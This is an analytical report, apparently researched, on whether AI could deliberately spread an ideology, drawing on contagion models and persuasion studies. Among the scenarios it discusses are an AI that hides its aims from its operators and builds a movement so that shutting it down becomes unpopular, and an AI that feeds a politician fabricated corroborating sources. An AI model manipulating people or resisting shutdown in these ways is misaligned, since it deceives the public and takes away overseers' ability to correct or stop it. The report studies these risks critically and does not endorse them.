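# Could an AI system deliberately engineer the spread of an ideology, and what capabilities would that require?

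## What it means to spread an ideology on purpose

Spreading an ideology on purpose means following a plan to get more people to adopt a connected set of beliefs and live by it. Churches, parties and revolutionary movements have done this for centuries, usually through many people working over many years. A capable AI system might do much of that work. It would have to find beliefs that people are ready to adopt, choose ideas likely to catch on, and create or amplify events that drive adoption. It might do this for a government, a party or a lone enthusiast, or to pursue its own aim.

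The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) notes that the word "ideology" is used in such different ways that there may be no single concept behind it. Some writers mean any comprehensive worldview, while others mean false beliefs that help support illegitimate power. Antoine Destutt de Tracy, the French scholar usually credited with coining the word, meant a science of ideas that was also a project for reforming its audience's ideas. Auburn University's *Ideology* gives a more everyday definition, a coherent set of basic beliefs that a sizable group shares and that purports both to explain how institutions work and to prescribe how they should work.

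This report uses a definition close to that one but wider. An ideology is a connected set of beliefs and values about how to organize society or how to live, which a group shares and acts on. This includes religions and ways of living as well as political doctrines. Calling something an ideology here does not imply that its beliefs are false or harmful.

### Opinions, messages and adherents

Changing someone's opinion, making a message popular, and winning lasting adherents who recruit others are three different things, but discussions of AI and propaganda often conflate them.

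AI systems are already good at changing opinions. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) reported that they out-persuaded expert humans across 18,978 text conversations. But an opinion about one policy is only a small part of an ideology. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse described "belief systems" whose elements are bound together by some form of "constraint", so that a change in one ought to force changes in others. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) tested this by giving people information about one issue, then measuring their attitudes on that issue and related ones. Attitudes on the target issue changed, but attitudes on the related issues mostly did not. This held even among political elites, whose opinions do line up neatly from left to right. The result still holds after the nine corrections later listed in *Errata*, with an average spillover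 that is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

There are exceptions, such as the doorstep conversations Coppock and Green mention about transgender rights, which also shifted views on gay rights, and Coppock and Green used convenience samples. Still, according to Keskintürk's *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* (2025), other researchers who looked for the same effect have rarely found it and often left their attempts unpublished. Coppock and Green suspect that elites hold such consistent views because other people scold them when their positions clash. If they are right, an ideology holds together largely because of its adherents' social circles, which a persuader who talks to people one at a time does not provide.

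Popularity can also mislead because a message can move people to act on something other than what its author intended. Upton Sinclair wrote his novel *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out that it did more to make the public demand food safety standards.

An adherent, by contrast, keeps the beliefs after the conversation ends, makes some sacrifice for them and recruits others. The group can grow without further outside help if each adherent recruits, on average, more than one other lasting adherent. If the average is below one, growth lasts only as long as someone keeps promoting the ideology.

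### What "deliberately" adds

Ideologies also spread without anyone directing them, which doesn't count as a campaign even though the result might be as bad. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how this could happen with AI: developers who train systems on naive customer feedback will tend to get systems that flatter people and reinforce their existing beliefs, even though no one set out to build a persuader. The essay also argues that ideologies which urge their followers to lock in their views and impose them on others tend to grow, and that highly persuasive AI could strengthen the selection for such ideologies.

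A deliberate effort to spread an ideology has a goal, a plan for reaching it, and adjustments based on results. The adjustments are probably the easiest part to test for. When other content starts to hold users' attention better than a doctrine does, a recommendation system that promoted the doctrine to keep users scrolling will drop it, while a system whose goal is to spread the doctrine will try another way to spread it.

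The goal of spreading an ideology may come from a person or from the AI itself. When a person uses AI as a tool, the person picks the ideology, judges the results and decides when to stop. Many influence operations (organised, usually covert attempts to shift what a public believes or talks about) could use AI in this way. An AI pursuing its own aim would have acquired that aim in training or during its work, without anyone asking for it, and would probably need to hide its activity from its operators as well as the public. In intermediate cases, someone gives a vague instruction, such as to make a movement grow, to an AI agent (a model that uses software and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction). The agent might then choose the audience, the arguments and even parts of the doctrine. The work is much the same in all these cases, but they differ in who could notice it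 and stop it.

An ideology can be spread deliberately without deceit. A campaign can change people's beliefs or actions through persuasion, which gives them reasons they can inspect and reject, or through manipulation, which deceives them or bypasses their judgement. Most real campaigns have probably used both.

### Five skills

The job divides roughly into five kinds of work:

1. Detecting latent receptivity, which is readiness to adopt an idea that people do not yet show in public, or do not yet know they have. Some of it stays out of sight because of preference falsification, where social pressure leads people to state a view they do not privately hold.
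2. Choosing or shaping ideas, so that they appeal to those people and still carry the intended content by the time a stranger repeats them. *The Jungle* failed here.
3. Winning and keeping adherents, including the dull part: people drift off, quarrel or lose interest, and somebody has to give them reasons to stay.
4. Creating or exploiting events. A scandal, a crackdown or a big demonstration can make an idea look urgent, or show the hesitant how many others already agree.
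5. Running and correcting the effort for months against opposition, while rivals answer back, platforms remove accounts and early guesses turn out wrong.

A system could be very good at one of these and useless at another. How much each one matters depends on how adoption spreads from person to person. Sociologists have had useful models of this since the 1970s.

### Thresholds and cascades

The classic model comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of other people who must act or believe before that person joins. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

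A crowd of 100 people is on the edge of a riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. This is a cascade, a chain of adoptions in which each triggers further ones.

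If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first rioter would still break the window, but nobody would join. Two people would now need to see two rioters before joining, and everyone else would need to see more. The riot would end with one participant, although the average threshold would have risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

In symbols, let $r(t)$ be the share of people acting at time $t$, and $F(x)$ the share whose thresholds are $x$ or lower. Then

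$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

and the process stops where $F(r) = r$. In the original crowd, whenever $n$ people are acting, $n+1$ people have thresholds of $n$ or lower, so the number keeps climbing until it runs out of people. In the altered crowd it sticks at one.

Granovetter imagined how newspapers would report on two nearly identical crowds in different towns. They would write that a crowd of radicals rioted in one town, and that a lone troublemaker broke a window in front of solid citizens in the other. Because such similar crowds can behave in opposite ways, it is risky to infer what a crowd's members wanted from what the crowd did. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) extends this point to a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1, meaning that each person will act once one other person has. All of them are more willing to act than nearly anyone in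 Granovetter's crowds, but nothing happens because nobody will go first.

Sudden jumps in the outcome do not depend on the artificially even spacing of the thresholds. Granovetter also tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. Whether someone joins also depends on whom they see rioting. A person with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters and 52 bystanders stays out. But if 20 of those 100 people are friends, 15 of the friends are rioting, and each friend counts double, the perceived share of rioters is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins.

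This is a problem for anyone trying to spread an ideology, because they could not work out whom to persuade from even a perfect survey of average opinion. In the model, a persuasive conversation lowers someone's threshold. In the crowd that stalled, lowering one person's threshold from 2 to 1 brings in 99 more people. Lowering another's from 80 to 50 takes far more persuasion but brings in nobody.

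In Granovetter's model, people always act as soon as their threshold is met and never before. Macy and Evtushenko replaced that rule with a probability, so that people close to their thresholds sometimes act early and sometimes hesitate. A little of this noise removed most of the unpredictability, because somebody usually acts early and bridges a gap in the thresholds. Noise can even start a cascade without an instigator, and both effects grow with the size of the group. The 100-person example therefore probably overstates how fragile mass movements are, though cascades can still stall at a level that does not match what people want. Both models also concern only a yes-or-no act. Granovetter proposed applying his to the spread of Nazi party membership in Weimar Germany, which is closer to the spread of an ideology than a riot is, but joining a party is only the visible part of adopting its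 beliefs.

### Simple and complex contagion

Everyone in the square can see everyone else, but in ordinary life people mostly see their own contacts, so an idea's spread depends on how many of those contacts it takes to pass it on. A simple contagion, such as measles or a football result, can spread through one contact, while a complex contagion needs reinforcement from several. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy set out this distinction in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007). Their examples include risky social movements.

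Centola (2022), in *Complex contagions*, gives four reasons why contact with one adopter may not persuade someone to adopt something new. It may be useful only if others use it too. It may be embarrassing or dangerous until others make it look legitimate. People may doubt that it is worth the sacrifice until they see others make that sacrifice. Or it may appeal only when people excite one another, as at a protest. All four reasons could easily apply to a demanding ideology.

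His best illustration comes from Facebook. In March 2013, as the US Supreme Court heard two cases on same-sex marriage, the Human Rights Campaign asked supporters to change their profile picture to a red and pink equals sign. Nearly three million people did so within a week. The Facebook researchers Bogdan State and Lada Adamic compared the campaign with other things that had spread on the site. They found that people typically passed on popular photos after a single contact, but most changed their profile picture only after seeing several others do it. Both actions took a couple of clicks, but displaying the equals sign carried a social risk because some friends would disapprove. *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) likewise reports, in its review of earlier work, that political hashtags need reinforcement from multiple sources, while more ordinary content often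 does not.

This is why a celebrity with a huge following may spread news well but a contested belief badly. If two people will each take up an unpopular cause once a fifth of their contacts have, the one with ten contacts needs to see two adopters, while the one with a thousand needs to see two hundred and until then sees more than eight hundred people who haven't joined. Centola calls these non-adopters countervailing influences, and argues that well-connected people tend to join late because they gained their position partly by paying attention to what others think. He told Penn Today that people mostly follow influencers who confirm what they already believe, so an influencer who brings them a dissonant idea may antagonise them. Douglas Guilbeault's example in McDermott (2021), *Well-connected members of tight-knit groups spread controversial ideas*, is a car worker who turns vegan along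 with two friends in the lunchroom, and who could do more for veganism in that factory than someone famous on YouTube.

Guilbeault and Centola (2021) tested this in *Topological measures for identifying and predicting the spread of complex contagions*. They argue that a complex contagion needs a chain of "wide bridges", places where enough ties join one cluster of people to the next to meet the thresholds on the far side. They scored people by the chains of wide bridges leading out from their neighbourhoods, and simulated contagions on 74 real friendship networks from American schools. When one contact was enough, everyone adopted wherever the contagion started. When adoption took between two and six contacts, starting from people with high scores reached more of the network than starting from the most popular people or from the brokers between groups. In records of a microfinance programme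 in 43 Indian villages, their measure identified the households whose neighbours went on to join better than standard measures of centrality did. Across whole villages, its correlation with uptake was 0.41, with a wide margin of error (0.04 to 0.69).

That is decent evidence about loans but weaker evidence about ideologies, and the researchers did not assign the starting households at random. Hana Shepherd, a sociologist who was not involved in the study, told McDermott that such simulations show when a model works but not when it falls short.

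Later work has weakened the theory somewhat. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, gave people some chance of adopting after one contact and a higher chance after several, which is more realistic than an all-or-nothing rule. In their model, the reach of random long-distance ties usually helps adoption spread at least as well as the reinforcement from tight clusters. Even under the conditions most favorable to clusters, clustered networks beat random ones by a 5% margin in only 22% of the cases the model covers. Their main comparison gives everybody the same number of contacts, so it bears more on bridges between groups than on celebrities. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) had already found that a little noise is enough to make long ties helpful. Field data do not easily settle the matter, because friends resemble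 each other and may adopt the same things anyway. *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy* (2025) also notes that even studies reporting complex contagion find that plenty of people adopt after one contact.

The best-supported claim is that people usually need more than one exposure to adopt contested beliefs that are risky or demanding to hold. The advice that often comes with it, to ignore how many people a message reaches and work through tightly knit groups at the edge of a network, is much less well supported.

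Whether a belief needs reinforcement may also depend on the society it enters. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (Lorenzetti, Szekely and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that does not fix the type of contagion in advance. Norms that required little sacrifice spread by simple contagion where people were not very conformist, while demanding norms in highly conformist populations needed several peers to take hold. On that account, the same doctrine could spread easily in one country and stall in another. Its spread is hard to predict even within a single network. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (Tschofenig and Guilbeault, 2025) shows through simulations and proofs that the routes of complex contagions often work in only one direction, more often from the edge of a network to its well-connected core than the reverse. The available routes depend on everyone's thresholds as well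 as on who knows whom, and a campaigner would rarely know the thresholds.

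## The case that a capable AI could do it

People who think an AI could deliberately spread an ideology usually accept that mass movements are hard to steer, but they argue that humans have done it anyway. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about how an AI might take power, cites Hitler, Lenin and Bonaparte and adds, "if he could do it so can an ASI!" An ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI far more capable than any person.

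No single work sets out the whole argument, but the pieces fit together like this:

1. People have spread ideologies on purpose, and a few of them won control of whole countries.
2. What they needed was mostly cognitive skill: understanding people, finding the right words, planning, and noticing when the moment had come. An AI has no body, but it could act through what the same post calls "a portfolio of human proxies".
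3. AI can match or exceed people at cognitive skills. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a thought experiment by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in which a "country of geniuses" appears in about 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman.
4. AI has advantages that no human campaigner has. It can talk to millions of people at once, with what Burtell and Woodside, in *Artificial Influence* (2023), call "unlimited social stamina". Its copies can work together, and people already let it into their private conversations.
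5. A capable enough AI could therefore spread an ideology on purpose.
6. It might be able to do so before AI surpasses people at everything else. *Ideological engineering and social control*, a forum post from 2017, put it most strongly: promoting approved opinions "requires nowhere near AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what a person can.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, that the work is mainly cognitive. Hardly anyone disputes that people have spread ideologies deliberately, and AI already out-persuades expert humans in text conversations. But if Lenin succeeded mainly because a war had wrecked the Russian state, or if people convert mainly because their friends have, then greater intelligence would help an AI less than it seems to.

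*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers the objection about luck. An AI could wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did, or help cause one. It could also back many people at once and then put more effort behind those who made progress. The paper adds that most dictators wanted power unusually badly, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before carrying them out. If success were pure luck, such people would be no more common among dictators than in the general population.

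That last point is right, but it doesn't prove as much as the argument requires. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has this kind of ambition and that nine dictators in ten had it. An ambitious person would then be 900 times as likely as the average person to become a dictator. If the average person's chance is one in 100 million, the ambitious person's is about one in 110,000, and someone who backed 1,000 such people at random would have less than a 1% chance of success. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that intent can greatly raise the odds of an outcome without giving anyone control over it. An AI's help would presumably improve each proxy's odds, but nobody knows by how much.

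The post also concedes that winning converts is very difficult, and that religions tend to grow through other means, such as high birth rates and military conquest. An AI starts without children or an army, so the history of religion supports the first premise less well than a list of dictators does. But an AI could offer believers something no preacher can, "a god that actually responds to prayers", which the post calls "a far, far easier sell".

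### Companions and assistants

Another version of the argument relies on how much time an AI could spend with each person, rather than on political genius. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas, Beth Barnes accepts that brief attempts to change people's politics achieve little. Canvassing has small effects, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Evolution should also have made people hard for strangers to manipulate. But friends and partners probably influence people far more than campaigns do, and campaigns can't give every voter that much personal attention. Barnes writes that persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". AI could remove that bottleneck even if it were no more persuasive per minute than a person.

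Barnes describes what success would look like in three cases:

- **A companion.** After some months, about half of the people offered one have an emotional bond with it. It influences their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and its maker fully controls the opinions it conveys.
- **An assistant.** It earns trust by being right about things that people can check, until about half of them trust it over their friends on things they can't check.
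- **A stranger.** People know from the start that the AI may be lying and can fake its evidence. About half of them still come away trusting it more than any other source, at least for the next few days.

Barnes estimated the chance that each would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, given something like $100 million of dedicated effort. The estimates, which Barnes called "very made-up", were 30% for the companion, 30% for the assistant and 15% for the stranger.

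Persuasion might come first because it is easier to train. AI systems learn best from tasks with quick and plentiful feedback. Conversations provide this because a developer can pay people to chat with the system and then ask them what they think. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations. A year-long plan, by contrast, takes a year to yield a single result. This is the best support for the claim about timing, but Barnes also noticed that what people say straight after a conversation may not be what they believe. Data on what they do months later is much harder to collect. An AI trained this way would be good at winning conversations but might not be good at gaining adherents.

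Burtell and Woodside give reasons why an AI might also be more persuasive than a human in each conversation. It can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will persuade best. It can put up with people who wear out everyone else. A doctor who wants a patient to exercise may wait months between appointments, while an AI can check in as often as works best and adjust its approach using what it learned from all its other patients. People seem willing to keep talking to chatbots. Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, averaged 23 conversational turns per session in its developers' own study, against nine for text conversations between humans. It had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020.

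In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei goes much further than Barnes. He thinks that far more powerful models that knew people's daily lives and influenced them over months or years could probably bring many people, perhaps most, to "any desired ideology or attitude". As evidence, he cites "AI psychosis" (delusions that some people develop while talking to chatbots) and "AI girlfriends". These cases show that today's AI can powerfully affect some people. But those people may be unusually vulnerable or lonely, and nobody chose their beliefs in advance, so the claim that future models could bring most people to any ideology is a guess.

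### Persuaded camps without an AI agent

None of this requires an AI with aims of its own. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) is about tools that people would use on each other. Some would analyse audiences and test messages, some would choose what people read, and some would chat with people. A "coach" would follow a conversation between two people and advise one on how to win over the other.

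Kokotajlo expects adherents of ideologies to use these tools on outsiders to recruit them and on themselves to strengthen their faith. An ideology with more adherents has more money and data for building better tools, which improve further with use. Central control of the tools would also discourage splits. He thinks the likely result is a rapid shift to "fewer, more powerful ideologies". Each camp would spread its ideology deliberately, but nobody would have planned the overall outcome.

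He adds that even a tool that made ideas replicate 10% more would be a big deal. That depends on how well the ideology was already spreading. If each adherent recruits 0.95 others on average, 1,000 founders lead to about 20,000 adherents in total before growth stops. A 10% improvement raises the average to 1.045, and the movement keeps growing until it runs short of receptive people. For an ideology whose adherents recruit only 0.5 others each, the same improvement raises the total from 2,000 to about 2,200. Slightly better persuasion could therefore greatly expand the few ideologies that are close to sustaining themselves, while making little difference to most fringe ones.

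Kokotajlo did not expect a catastrophe. He thought the tools would probably improve slowly, defences would improve too, and public reasoning would get worse, but not massively. He put about a 5% chance on this problem being more important than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

*Risks from AI persuasion* takes this idea further, arguing that people who fear manipulation by a rival's AI have a reason to limit themselves and their children to material that matches their own ideology. In the extreme case, society splits into "isolated ideological clades", groups that have grown so far apart that they can barely cooperate. Barnes supports the point about incentives with an argument, but the futures described next are stories. In the pessimistic one, schools use AI tutors to instil an ideology, and a short video may be enough to hack someone's mind.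 In the much milder story that Barnes labels "central", after ten years 1% of people have given money to an AI-run cult or regularly chat with an AI that promotes one, and authoritarian states' AI tutors are not significantly better at indoctrination than existing schools.

A reader who replied to Barnes thought even this focused too much on exotic possibilities. The reader instead imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubling the effect of each hour of propaganda, so that the ideologies with the newest tools take ground from the rest, as armies do. The reader made up these figures and wished someone would collect real ones.

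An AI that talks to everyone might also change how an ideology spreads. Human movements persuade some people, who then persuade others. Burtell and Woodside suggest that an AI could instead persuade millions of people directly, and so change mass opinion quickly. That would avoid some of the difficulties of spreading an ideology through social networks, but someone who won't join an unpopular cause until several friends have joined would still wait for those friends, whatever an AI had told each of them in private. Burtell and Woodside note that nobody yet knows whether people conform to an AI in private conversation as they do to the people around them.

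The AI could instead impersonate many supporters. Burtell and Woodside write that the Chinese government is thought to enlist people to post in its favour so that it looks more popular than it is, and they expect automation to make such impersonation much cheaper. If it worked, people would see what looked like reinforcement from many contacts. But this is manipulation rather than persuasion, and opponents could find and expose it.

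### Searching for ideas that spread

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the possibility that AI could find both a doctrine and ways to sell it, whereas a persuader usually starts with the doctrine. They list "viral ideologies" among the problems that would arise if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with historical examples. The lie that Jews murdered Christians to use their blood in rituals lasted for centuries. Belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. It took a war to defeat fascism because arguments had failed. An ideology can also have features that protect it from criticism, such as requiring believers to ignore contrary evidence or explain it away. Until now, ideologies have acquired these features through accident or a founder's intuition.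 MacAskill and Moorhouse think more advanced AI could "aggressively search and optimise for this kind of virality", much as an engineer tries many designs and keeps the ones that perform best.

Meanwhile, a check on harmful ideas might weaken. False beliefs have often hurt the people who hold them. A farmer who is wrong about when to sow goes hungry, and the neighbours notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this pressure to soften as people's survival and success come to depend less on what they believe. Ideologies would then be getting better at spreading just as mistakes were becoming less harmful to the people who make them, and the combination might overwhelm the ways societies find and correct their errors.

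The historical cases show that harmful ideas can spread widely without AI, but not that anyone could find such an idea on demand. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise that possibility but give no estimate. A search needs a measure of success. Shares and clicks come in within hours, but it takes years to see whether people still live by a doctrine and teach it to their children, so a search guided by quick results might find catchy slogans instead of lasting ideologies. The point about survival also seems weaker for religion and politics than for farming. A villager who believed in witches rarely suffered for it, which may be one reason the belief lasted so long.

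MacAskill and Moorhouse also list forces that could work against this. People might become more stubborn and suspicious once they know that AI can argue well for anything, AI could check facts and arguments, and customers may prefer honest models. But they warn that AI able to disrupt a society's reasoning may well arrive before the society can use AI to manage the disruption.

### When the AI is the planner

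*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a forum post from 2025, is the fullest description of an AI that builds a movement for its own purposes. The AI runs in one large data centre and can't move elsewhere without losing much of its ability. If it tried to seize anything physical, people would notice and might shut it down. It therefore tries to make shutting it down unpopular, and gives its movement a message with several layers. Core believers respond to bold, quasi-religious imagery. A wider public can treat the religion as a metaphor for a prosperous partnership between people and AI. The most sophisticated readers conclude that the AI is going to win and that they would do better to help it. People who understand one layer also have a reason not to explain it to people at the layers below.

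The story's underlying argument does not depend on its details. What people allow an AI to do depends on their values, so an AI that changed those values could loosen its own restrictions without breaking any rule. The rest is imagined, and the post describes the account as "highly speculative". It assumes a long period in which AI understands people extremely well but cannot rapidly improve itself, and in which a single AI is far ahead of the others. It also relies on an unsourced claim that 25 to 30% of the public readily take up fanatical new beliefs. Keeping the layers apart might be hard too, since a single defector could publish the cynical version, although parties and churches have survived worse exposure. In a later comment, the author describes using ChatGPT to make a sample image that put an AI in place of the giant sovereign associated with Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, but thought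 it looked stupid and probably wasn't clever enough to work.

A reader's comment under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes a likeable but not necessarily smart AI that hardly plans. Several talented people become attached to it and start working together on its behalf, perhaps without being asked. They might improve its abilities, discredit its opponents or win over a politician who normally avoids computers. The AI's main role is to be someone they all trust. The commenter suspects that even five slightly above-average people with different skills could achieve a lot if they trusted each other completely.

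This version largely avoids the problem with premise 2, because the people supply the skill. It is also the easiest to picture, since many movements began with a small, devoted core. But a core is only a start, and the commenter saw a difficulty even in assembling one. The most useful recruits would be people such as engineers and security experts, who tend to be young and male. The people the commenter had seen declare love for a chatbot were mostly older, and about four fifths were women. This is a casual observation, but most of these scenarios have less evidence behind them.

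*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post from early 2026, describes a persuader that works through many sources at once, unlike a salesman. It opens with a story in which a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers didn't intend, wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI makes the claim itself, and over a month nearly everything else the politician sees supports it, until six sources agree, all of which trace back to the AI. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think tank publishes charts showing that the adviser's past suggestions were misguided. Emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic, demand action on the issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI presents the worst counterarguments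 available.

The invented story rests on an argument about incentives. If an AI is usually right, politicians benefit from trusting it, and one who checks everything will be slower than rivals who don't. The politician in the story had already ignored the AI once, over an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

The post answers three objections. The first is that governments will be slow to adopt AI. The post replies that adoption is already under way, citing US defense secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network. This shows that officials will use AI, though not that they will believe it. The second objection is that people are stubborn. People are stubborn mostly about beliefs that touch their identity or interests, and an AI could often frame a claim so that it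 threatened neither. The third objection is that the truth will come out, but anyone with a correction may have to get it past the AI that sorts and summarises a politician's information. A rival AI might expose the lie if it had a motive and an opportunity, but a politician who saw two trusted AIs disagree might not know what to think.

This scenario fits complex contagion better than the others do, because the target seems to hear the same thing from several independent contacts. But it falls well short of spreading an ideology. The post's claim is only that AI could persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", and Coppock and Green's experiments suggest that changing one opinion usually doesn't change related ones. Unlike a false rumour about one adviser, which can stay private, a doctrine also has to circulate in public, where many more people can examine it. The scenario also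 doesn't support the idea that such persuasion will come early, since it assumes AI that already outperforms humans at every job that can be done remotely.

The planner could also be a person with privileged access to AI. Kastner (2025) wrote *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* as one of a few plausible stories that seemed about equally likely. Amodei, who runs an AI company, includes AI companies among the possible culprits, though he worries more about governments, most of all China's. He expects that any way of immunising people against AI propaganda would require comparably powerful AI. Even a balance of power between countries might not protect citizens from their own government, because the citizens would have no powerful AI.

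In 2017, before today's chatbots, *Ideological engineering and social control* predicted that AI would learn to model a population's preferences and likely reactions, so that governments could test ideological messages before releasing them. One reader saw no reason why AI would shift the balance between governments and their critics, since dissenting ideas have frequently spread even though governments have always had more resources and the power to make the laws.

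## The case that lasting limits would stop it

Sceptics accept that AI is good at changing minds in conversation, but they argue that a lack of good conversation was never the main obstacle to spreading an ideology. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to shift a view they already hold. In what he describes as probably the largest public study so far, more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 AI models, and their attitudes moved by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Simon compares this to someone who mildly dislikes beer becoming lukewarm about it but still preferring white wine.

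Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in elections and influence operations, found very little, and attributes the gap between this and experimental results to the way the experiments work. Participants sign up, so the AI has their attention from the start, whereas a canvasser first has to get people to listen. Their willingness to take part also suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. The AI can write long, coherent paragraphs, and people treat it as a trusted source by default. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion".

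The best evidence of AI's skill at persuasion partly supports this argument. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) traced the AI's advantage largely to how much information it could deliver and how quickly. When they limited it to human reply speed and message length, coached experts tied with it. Delivering more information faster is of little use with someone who will read only two sentences.

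But AI also has effects outside opinion surveys. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour such as signing real petitions. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. Accounts run by the AI model GPT-4o changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. Nobody paid the people they replied to or told them they were in a study. Those people had asked for counterarguments, though, so the AI did not have to win their attention or overcome a refusal to listen.

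These difficulties can stop an AI for good only if they hold even against one far more capable than any person. A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggested that humans may be harder to surpass at persuasion than at mathematics, because evolution has long rewarded persuasive people but not mathematicians. The commenter already doubted this argument, and AI has since beaten experts in conversation. The sceptics' other proposed limits do not depend on conversational skill.

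### Finite attention

People have a fixed number of waking hours, and political messages compete for those hours with work, family and entertainment. If AI produces ten times as many messages, the average message gets a tenth of the attention. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay by Simon and Sacha Altay, treats limited attention as the main bottleneck for AI misinformation. Extra messages also matter only if people want more than they can already get, and the internet is full of material that hardly anyone looks at.

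Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, split persuasion into two steps: people must receive a message before they can accept it. To test the first step, they ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot. At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. Even if those conversations worked as well as the ones in their experiments, they would win only 57,000 votes. David Rand, a senior author of studies in which chatbots changed voters' preferences, accepts that the bots work only if people engage with them, which AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) calls a high bar.

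A more intelligent AI might produce better advertisements, but people would have no more time to look at them, and competitors would improve theirs too. However, AI assistants already have people's attention. Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) cites a study in which more than a quarter of US adults, and nearly 40% of those under 50, used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. Getting attention is therefore a serious obstacle for an outsider with a campaign bot, but a much smaller one for whoever controls a popular assistant, or for the assistant itself if it has aims of its own.

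A companion chatbot might lose its users' attention if it started preaching. The psychologist Anat Perry told the Harvard Gazette that chatbots always agree with their users and take their side. If that is part of why people come back, pressing an unwelcome doctrine could drive them away. The chatbot would have to introduce the doctrine slowly, or begin with people who already partly agreed.

An ideology also needs fewer people to get started than a party needs to win an election. A response rate below 1% is very low for a campaign that wants half the electorate, but 1.1 million conversations would be plenty for a movement looking for its first thousand devoted members. However, people who will chat for a dollar may not be willing to give up weekends for a cause.

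### Trust, identity and shared stakes

People cannot check most of what they hear, so they judge the source by its record and what it has to lose. Simon and Altay point out that a poor phone video shared by the BBC has more impact than a polished one shared by an ordinary social media user. AI can improve the video but not the reputation of whoever posts it. In a 2024 survey they cite, only 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and information, and 7% used it for that.

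Shared stakes matter most when a belief requires sacrifice. However clever it is, an AI that urges you to strike won't lose wages with you the way a colleague would.

Being an AI seems to be less of a handicap in changing opinions, though, than one might expect. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and it was equally persuasive either way. In experiments that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. Tomaino's example is whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, which few people care about deeply. Hedrih (2026) also cautions in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that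 an AI may seem more neutral in a scientific study than elsewhere.

A visible motive seems to reduce persuasion more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots became less persuasive when people learned beforehand that the chatbots were trying to persuade them. The test used issues on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most experiments force people to see the AI's message and never ask whether they consider such outreach legitimate. Their experiment in the US and Britain tested whether people penalize outreach for trying to persuade and for using AI.

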